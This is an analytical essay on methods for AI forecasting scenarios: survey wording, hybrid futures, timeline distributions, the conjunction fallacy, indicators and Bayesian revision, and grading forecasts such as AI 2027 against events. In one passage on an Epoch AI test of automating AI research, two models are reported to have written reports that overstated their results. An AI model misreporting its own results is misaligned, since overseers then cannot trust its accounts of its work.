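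By early December 2025 the institute had changed its wording. In the version that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose rapid progress and 28 percent will choose slow progress. The correction was justified. One of the participating forecasters had urged Bouchard to revise her views in light of the result, then admitted that he had misread the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would get the most votes.

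How much the mistake matters depends on how well people expect the 2030 panel to judge. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10 percent chance, and expects 80 percent of panelists to choose it if it happens and 15 percent to choose it if it does not. The expected share of panelists choosing rapid progress is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 21.5 percent, so the expert's answer would be close to LEAP's 23 percent. The table shows the beliefs that would produce the LEAP averages under three assumptions about the future panel.

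| Panelists in 2030 | Implied chance of slow | Implied chance of moderate | Implied chance of rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choose the right scenario | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| 70% choose the right one, and the rest split evenly between the other two | 24% | 62% | 15% |
| 70% choose the right one, and the rest choose a neighbouring one | 30% | 48% | 23% |

The last row's assumption is more realistic than the middle row's, because few people would confuse slow progress with rapid progress. Under that assumption, the correction is tiny. These figures assume that respondents answered the question as written, but at least one did not. Moderate progress remains the most likely answer in every row, so the dispute casts more doubt on the 23 percent figure for rapid progress than on the ranking.

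### Where the mixed futures go

Panelists had to choose one of three options for a future that might fit none of them. This problem matters more for hybrid scenarios than the wording dispute, which has distracted from it. Murphy and colleagues told panelists that progress might be slow in some abilities and fast in others, and asked them to choose the best match "in sum". One panelist expected rapid progress in most areas but only moderate progress in robotics, a hybrid future that would count as rapid.

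Karger and colleagues list five areas that the scenarios cover. If slow progress in an area scores 1, moderate 2 and rapid 3, the average score shows roughly which scenario a future fits.

| Future | Research | Problem solving | Creativity | Agency | Robotics | Average | Nearest box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate in everything | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | Moderate |
| Brilliant at science, weak elsewhere | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | Moderate |
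| Excellent on a computer, clumsy in a kitchen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | Rapid |

The 49 percent for moderate progress therefore covers both an ordinary intermediate future and one in which AI transforms science while office work hardly changes. A government would need different policies for the two. The category a future falls into also depends on how each panelist weights the areas. A panelist who thinks robotics matters as much as the other four areas together would score the last future at 2.0 and call it moderate.

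The scenarios in Karger and colleagues' study ignore adoption, so the hybrid with the most supporters, fast capabilities and slow diffusion, always counts as rapid progress. The 14 percent that economists gave to rapid progress therefore includes this hybrid and is not their probability for the rapid pole. The study makes it possible to separate the hybrid from the pole, because participants also forecast economic growth assuming each scenario came true.

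The median economist expected that even with rapid AI progress, the American economy would grow by 3.3 percent a year in the five years to 2030 and by 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual uncertainties for the earlier period, 90 percent of the probability lay below 6.4 percent growth. Multiplying this by the 14 percent probability of rapid progress gives roughly a 13 percent chance of rapid progress with growth below 6.4 percent, and about a 1 percent chance of rapid progress with faster growth. This is an approximation, since the economists who thought rapid progress more likely may also have expected more growth from it. It still suggests that nearly all the probability economists give to rapid progress falls in hybrid scenarios.

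The figure for 2030 partly reflects timing, because AI that reaches the rapid scenario at the end of the period has little time to affect the average. Timing does not explain the low forecast for the late 2040s. Those economists either expect obstacles to adoption to last for decades or find it hard to imagine growth far outside historical experience. Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' long-run disagreement came mostly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from how soon they expected it to arrive. A middle scenario that varies only the pace of AI progress would leave out most of that disagreement.

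The best available way to estimate a hybrid's probability is to ask in steps, as Karger and colleagues did. The team first asks how likely the capability is, then how likely slow adoption is given that capability. In the Anthropic Institute's survey, American adults answered separate questions about capability and use but gave no probabilities.

### When the middle date is the least likely one

People often summarise forecasts of AGI by their median date, but the median can be a poor guide to what will happen. This invented forecast has one peak before the median and another after it.

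| Period | Chance that AGI arrives | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 45% | 11% |
| 2031–2035 | 10% | 2% |
| 2036–2050 | 45% | 3% |

The cumulative probability of AGI reaches 50 percent in mid-2033, which falls in the least likely of the three periods. A ministry that plans for AGI in about 2033 has a 45 percent chance of being too late and a 45 percent chance of being too early. It would do better with one scenario for 2029 and one for the 2040s. A 2033 scenario is not the expected case, though it could still serve as a stress test.

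The main argument that real AI timelines look like this concerns inputs. Companies have been increasing the computing power, money and researchers behind AI much faster than the economy grows, and they cannot do so for long. If the largest training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year, it reaches $81 billion after four years and $59 trillion after ten, about twice the annual output of the United States. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024) under the slogan "this decade or bust", and Benjamin Todd made a similar case in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025). On this view, AGI either arrives while inputs are growing this fast or may take a long time.

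The argument is sound, but it does not produce a second peak. Suppose each tenfold increase in inputs has the same chance of leading to AGI. While inputs triple every year, a tenfold increase takes about two years. Once they grow by only 10 percent a year, it takes about 24. The yearly chance of AGI then drops to less than a tenth of what it was and stays there, which gives one peak followed by a long, low tail. A second peak would need a separate cause, such as governments agreeing to hold AI back until about 2040, as in AI 2040's Plan A, or researchers finding a new method after the current one stops yielding progress.

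The length of the later period also matters. If the last 45 percent in the table were spread over 2036 to 2065, the chance per year would be 1.5 percent, lower than in 2031–2035, and the median would fall in the tail with no dip around it.

Nobody knows when the surge will end, which weakens the argument further. Murphy and colleagues report that some panelists expected energy to be the main limit on progress, while others thought competition and national security would bring in enough investment to overcome such limits. If the slowdown could come in any year from 2028 to 2036, the sharp drop becomes a gentle decline. Growth may also continue for a while after spending levels off, because chips and algorithms keep improving and companies still have the computers they bought. And if AI does a growing share of the research, a shortage of human researchers need not slow it.

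Expert forecasts show no obvious dip. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert put the chance at 25 percent by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. That is about 2 percentage points a year between 2039 and 2065, but three dates could easily miss a five-year trough. They could also miss a split between experts who expect AGI soon and experts who expect it much later, with each expert's own forecast having a single peak.

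The widely quoted median of 2050 also leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel does not agree before 2100. Including it gives a 40 percent chance of agreement by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the chance reaches 50 percent in about 2057. This calculation treats the median answers to two questions as if one person had given both. Asking people for the probability of each period would show the shape of the distribution directly and take them no longer than giving three dates.

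### Detail makes a scenario less likely and more believable

Adding a detail to a scenario can never make it more likely. Every future in which hospitals adopt AI slowly because of a court ruling is also a future in which hospitals adopt AI slowly, so the version with the court ruling cannot be more likely. If a story depends on eight developments and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all eight happen is 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent.

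People often judge a detailed description to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic experiments on this in 1983. They described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85 percent chose the feminist bank teller. The extra detail suited Linda, and people judged how well the description fitted her instead of how many women it could apply to.

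Their test on professional forecasters is closer to scenario work. At a conference in 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The typical estimate was 0.14 percent for a suspension for any reason and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it seem more likely.

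Some psychologists argue that these results partly reflect how people understand the word "probable", which in conversation can mean something like "plausible". In later experiments, the error was much less common when people estimated how many out of a hundred cases fitted each description. Reviewers of a scenario can use the same format. They might imagine a hundred futures in which AI automates its own research by 2030, and estimate how many have hospitals that still use little AI in 2035.

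Judging several detailed scenarios does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, a co-author of both the LEAP report and the economists' study, described scenario exercises he had run with political experts. The experts imagined different ways a country's future might unfold and judged how likely each was. As they did so, their probabilities rose until those for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 percent. Open-minded experts, who were normally the better forecasters, were more prone to this than experts committed to one big idea, because they could find something believable in every story.

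A team that writes four AI scenarios could easily end up with probabilities of 40, 35, 30 and 25 percent, which add up to 130. Dividing each by 1.3 makes the total 100 but leaves no room for futures nobody wrote down. A safer method is to first set aside a share for "none of these", then have someone who has not read the stories estimate the rest from short definitions.

A hybrid needs a chain of events to show that it is possible, but each added event makes it less likely to happen exactly as written. The solution is to give a probability to the broad outcome and present the story as one example of how it could come about. Suppose a team thinks very capable AI by 2030 has a 30 percent chance, and that slow adoption would then have a 50 percent chance. The hybrid, which combines the two, has a 15 percent chance. If a tenth of those slow-adoption futures include a court ruling against a hospital,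 the story with the ruling has a 1.5 percent chance. Readers who dismiss the ruling have then rejected only a tenth of the hybrid's probability.

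## Checking scenarios against events and revising them

A hybrid scenario that had a 15 percent chance last year may deserve a different probability today. Teams can track such changes with indicators, which are regularly measured quantities that would take different values in different scenarios. It is best to choose them while writing the scenario, because afterwards it is easy to find figures that fit any story.

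### Choosing what to watch

The table lists four indicators and the value each might have at the end of 2028 under each kind of scenario. The thresholds are invented, though the unemployment figures are close to those in Korinek and colleagues' three cases for 2030.

| Indicator | Gradual pole | Intermediate | Hybrid: fast labs, slow diffusion | Rapid pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress at the leading company (2024 = 1) | Below 2 | 2 to 4 | Above 5 | Above 5 |
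| Month-long research projects that AI completes alone | Below 20% | 20–60% | Above 80% | Above 80% |
| Large American firms that have rebuilt core work around AI | Below 15% | 15–40% | Below 15% | Above 40% |
| Unemployment among American cognitive workers | About 3% | 4–6% | About 3% | Above 10% |

The hybrid matches the rapid pole in the first two rows and the gradual pole in the last two. To recognise it, a team needs at least one indicator from the labs and one from the wider economy.

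The intermediate scenario needs two thresholds on every indicator, because events can overshoot it or fall short of it. *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows a convenient way to set them. In each of five areas, such as mathematics and game design, the author gave AI about an 80 percent chance of completing one task by the end of the year and about a 20 percent chance of completing a harder one. If the forecasts were sound, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Completing four of the harder tasks would mean that progress was faster than the author expected, while completing only one of the easier tasks would mean that it was slower.

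Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so the first two rows can't test their thesis. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they complain that the two camps disagree even about things people can observe now, such as the speed of diffusion. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a warning system that reports when agents cross the thresholds for large effects in particular fields. They think crossing such a threshold is necessary for large effects but not always sufficient.

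A middle scenario also needs an indicator for whatever keeps it from turning into one of the extremes. If liability law keeps AI out of hospitals in the scenario, for example, the team should track court rulings and insurance terms, which may change years before hospital statistics do.

### When the indicators disagree

Suppose a team finds that AI progress at the leading company is six times faster than in 2024, but that few firms have rebuilt their work around AI. The team can estimate how likely each finding would be in each scenario, multiply those chances by the scenario's starting probability, and rescale the products to add up to 100 percent. This is better than averaging the two findings, which would point to the intermediate scenario. The figures below are invented.

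| Scenario | Starting probability | Chance of very fast labs | Chance that few firms have changed | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 25% | 5% | 80% | 1.0% | 5% |
| Intermediate | 35% | 10% | 30% | 1.1% | 5% |
| Hybrid | 25% | 80% | 80% | 16.0% | 83% |
| Rapid | 15% | 80% | 10% | 1.2% | 6% |

The disagreement is good evidence for the hybrid, which predicts it, and counts against the intermediate scenario. But the team has to allow for delay, because if firms need two years to reorganise, few will have done so early in a rapid takeoff either. Raising the 10 percent in the last row to 60 percent lowers the hybrid's probability to 63 percent and raises the rapid pole's to 29 percent.

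Two comparisons of AI progress with the AI 2027 scenario reached different conclusions in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled and METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. They concluded that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. Naam used OpenAI's records of its own work and found that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete with 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than in the scenario.

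METR's estimate and Naam's figures may both be right, because the estimate concerns well-defined tasks at one company and the figures concern messy work at another. A team should settle such differences before it changes any probability.

Agreement between indicators can also mislead. In August 2026 AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, estimated when automated coding would arrive using METR's time horizons, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The group was encouraged that the three dates were close, but admitted that it might have chosen inputs that favoured its existing views. All three indicators come from AI companies, so the dates would be just as close in a world where other firms hardly changed.

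### Scoring a middle scenario

*A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025), published on 1 June 2025, responded to *AI 2027*'s call for competing stories. It uses "medium" for futures in which AI has large effects without becoming superintelligent. In its story, AI can do most jobs reliably by 2027, but about 4 percent of people remain clearly smarter than the best systems. AI research needs people like that, so it is hard to automate and no takeoff follows. Unemployment still reaches 25 percent by the end of 2029. The scenario is a hybrid because it combines the rapid pole's job losses with the gradual pole's limits on self-improvement.

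| Claim | Date in the story | Record to early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model scores 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge | Late autumn 2025 | Best score 37.2% at the end of 2025 | Missed, not by much |
| GPT-6 appears | Summer 2026 | In use by October 2026 | Close |
| Agents are about as reliable as people | Summer 2026 | OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours | Missed |
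| Hiring for knowledge work is down by over two thirds | Autumn 2026 | Hiring has stalled, but employment is almost level | Missed |
| Models have saturated most benchmarks from 2025 | Winter 2026–27 | They have largely solved many of them | Mostly held |
| US unemployment reaches 6% | Winter 2026–27 | 4.0% in November | Very unlikely |
| AI research resists significant automation | Spring 2027 | AI speeds up research but has failed a test of invention | Half held |

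The claims about benchmarks and releases were fairly accurate. *2025 in AI predictions* gives the exam score, and Chandra and colleagues had tested GPT-6 on physics problems by October 2026, in *TheoPhysEval*. Version numbers are weak indicators because companies can name models however they like. The story has a Claude 4.7 Opus in November 2025, while *hurtling through 2026* reports that the real Claude Opus 4.7 was finishing a Pokémon game in May 2026.

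The claims about jobs did badly. HRD America reported in December 2026 that unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, hiring had stalled and payrolls had slipped by 6,000. If hiring for knowledge work had dropped by two thirds, so that firms replaced only a third of the cognitive workers who quit in Korinek and colleagues' model, the economy would have lost about 0.26 percent of its jobs every month, or roughly 400,000. Other employers would have had to add nearly that many jobs to keep November's loss to 6,000. The winter has only just begun, but for unemployment to reach 6 percent, more than three million more people would have to be out of work within about three months.

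The evidence on AI research is mixed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-invented one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task. These results are roughly what Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues expected.

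METR's findings at Anthropic point the other way. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, AI alone multiplies the pace by about 2^0.8, or 1.7. By the slow-step formula, a speed-up of 1.7 requires AI to have taken over at least 41 percent of the work, however fast it does its share. In the story, automating even part of AI research is barely worthwhile by the winter of 2027–28. Both could be true if AI already does much of the coding and experimenting but has few good ideas for new methods. *A Medium Scenario* treats AI research as one kind of work that needs one level of intelligence, but it should have separated coding and experimenting from devising new methods.

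Mathematics is a harder test of the story. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Earlier that autumn, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #190*, OpenAI had released solutions to hundreds of mathematics problems. These results do not strictly contradict the story, in which models can surpass every human at fairly narrow tasks with checkable answers. But AI in the story also stumbles in "other frontier fields", and mathematics is surely one. Because the story exempts checkable tasks, its claimed ceiling on intelligence can be tested only where answers are hard to check, and good measurements are scarce there.

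The story got part of its mixture nearly backwards. In it, AI becomes reliable first and falls short of brilliance. By late 2026, AI was brilliant at some problems with checkable answers but still failed at more than half of OpenAI's ordinary research tasks of a few hours. That probably explains much of the story's error about jobs, since employers can't easily replace staff with agents that need constant checking. The broad idea of rapid progress that stops short of fully automated research held up. The job losses could still come if reliability improves, so a revised version might keep them but date them later, and use success on ordinary work as the indicator.

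### An older forecast

Kokotajlo wrote the essay "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He described each year in turn, continuing from the last. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024. The totals here are sums of the page's yearly figures, because its printed totals for the last two categories do not match those figures.

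| Year predicted | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

Predictions about later years were less accurate, but accuracy also depended on the kind of prediction. Collier (2026) went through the essay with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves before answering, teams of agents that check one another's work, and useful AI assistants in 2026. He was wrong about how developers would train agents, which he thought would involve games such as Diplomacy. He also predicted that the chip shortage would ease in 2024, but it got worse and most new chip factories were late.

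Kokotajlo's largest error was about politics. He expected a flood of AI propaganda, with liberals and conservatives using entirely separate technology by 2026. He had assumed that technology companies would keep moderating political speech in ways that favoured the left, and that their opponents would build their own internet. Instead, many companies stopped, and some began to favour the right. AI as Normal Technology calls his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but says his social ones were mostly wrong, even in direction, and notes that he conceded the point. In the interview he was less sure, because nobody outside the platforms can measure how much bots affect opinion.

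Some of Kokotajlo's predictions about social effects held up. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, which was if anything too low. He predicted how many people would use AI well, but predicted badly what companies and political movements would do with it. In a hybrid scenario with fast capabilities and slow diffusion, predictions about how institutions will use AI are less reliable because they depend on what firms, courts and governments decide. Those predictions need wider ranges and more frequent checks.

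### Revising the dates of AI 2027

AI 2027's authors have changed their forecast dates for AGI a great deal. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median dates up to January 2026. In April, AI Futures Project moved both medians about a year and a half earlier, and the last row shows the new dates.

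| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (AI 2027 published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

Several newspapers reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast from 2027, but they were comparing his old most likely year with his new median. His median had moved by about two and a half years. Anyone who revises a scenario should publish the same statistic each time, or readers will make this mistake.

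The team also compares the pace of real events with the scenario's. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the real pace at about 65 percent of the scenario's. At that pace, events set in December 2027, 32 months after the scenario's publication, would take 49 months and arrive in May 2029. Results varied widely between predictions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion, while the best mid-2025 score on a test of fixing software bugs was 74.5 percent, against a predicted 85. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories raises the estimated pace to 75 percent, partly because seven of them concern computing power.

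Averaging progress as a percentage of a scenario's pace assumes that events follow the scenario's path at a different speed, so it can't detect a hybrid. If capabilities advanced at 100 percent of the scenario's pace and adoption at 40 percent, the average of 70 percent would not match the pace of either one.

By August AI Futures Project estimated 70 to 90 percent, but it had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, so part of the rise may come from the change in method. In the story, the Chinese government had merged its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently had not happened in reality. The worst miss was on how much AI preoccupies the public, and the team wondered whether it had chosen a bad measure. It may have, but a team that replaces every indicator that misses will always appear to be on track. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades Aschenbrenner's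 2024 essay, guards against this by stating in advance what evidence would overturn each verdict.

Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts again in November, after METR's report. They all expected AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

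The revision relies heavily on an uncertain estimate of how much overall progress has sped up. AI 2027 assumes that algorithms account for half of progress. On that assumption, an overall speed-up of 1.7 implies a multiplier of 2.4 on algorithmic research, and the story reaches a multiplier of 3 in January 2027. If total progress is only 1.3 times the old rate, the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives a multiplier of about 1.5, which the story has in early 2026. Reality would then be well behind the story instead of five months ahead.

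Others revised their forecasts less. Thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also warned against plans that need more time than that and, equally, against plans with no fallback if things take longer. A scenario builder can follow this advice by tying policies to events, such as the first research team with no human members, so that the plan still works when the median forecast changes.

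### The British scenarios, three years apart

The Government Office for Science built its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) quickly for the 2023 AI Safety Summit but did not publish them until April 2025. The June 2026 edition gave job losses their own axis because reviewers objected that the old axis for AI use mixed how widely people use AI with how it affects jobs. The office also moved constraints such as scarce chips from the ownership axis to the capability axis, and renamed "safety" as "security" and "level and distribution of use" as "adoption".

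The split made possible a new kind of hybrid, Augmented Growth, which combines high adoption with little displacement. A single axis could not show that combination. The office added the scenario for balance, having deliberately left out largely favourable futures in 2023. Augmented Growth replaced Unpredictable Advanced AI, whose main ideas went into Take-Off.

The largest change was at the bottom of the capability scale. In 2023 a score of 1 meant systems limited to "call and response" under human oversight. In 2026 it means AI that can automate many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones.

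| 2023 scenario | Capability | Closest 2026 scenario | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | Slow Burn | 1 |
| AI 'Wild West' | 3 | Open Frontier | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | Transformation Economy | 3 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | Take-Off (merged) | 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | Take-Off | 5 |
| None | – | Augmented Growth | 3 |

The "Wild West" scenario scored at the midpoint in 2023, and its successor, Open Frontier, scores at the minimum. The score fell partly because the story changed, since the Government Office for Science says Open Frontier now represents a slowdown. It also fell because the minimum now represents more capable AI, which is why Slow Burn has the same score as AI Disappoints although Slow Burn's AI is much more capable. The scores are relative to current AI, so readers cannot compare them directly between editions. Scoring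 a few fixed tasks in every edition would solve this.

A middle scenario for AI capabilities can therefore become the lower bound within three years. Kokotajlo told Collier that in AI "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked". The moderates have done better on jobs. Unemployment of 6 percent was a middling claim in 2025 and is still well above the actual rate. A team that responded to faster AI by shifting all its scenarios towards the rapid extreme would make its employment figures less accurate. Each dimension needs to be revised separately, and its lowest value should be one that events have not already passed.
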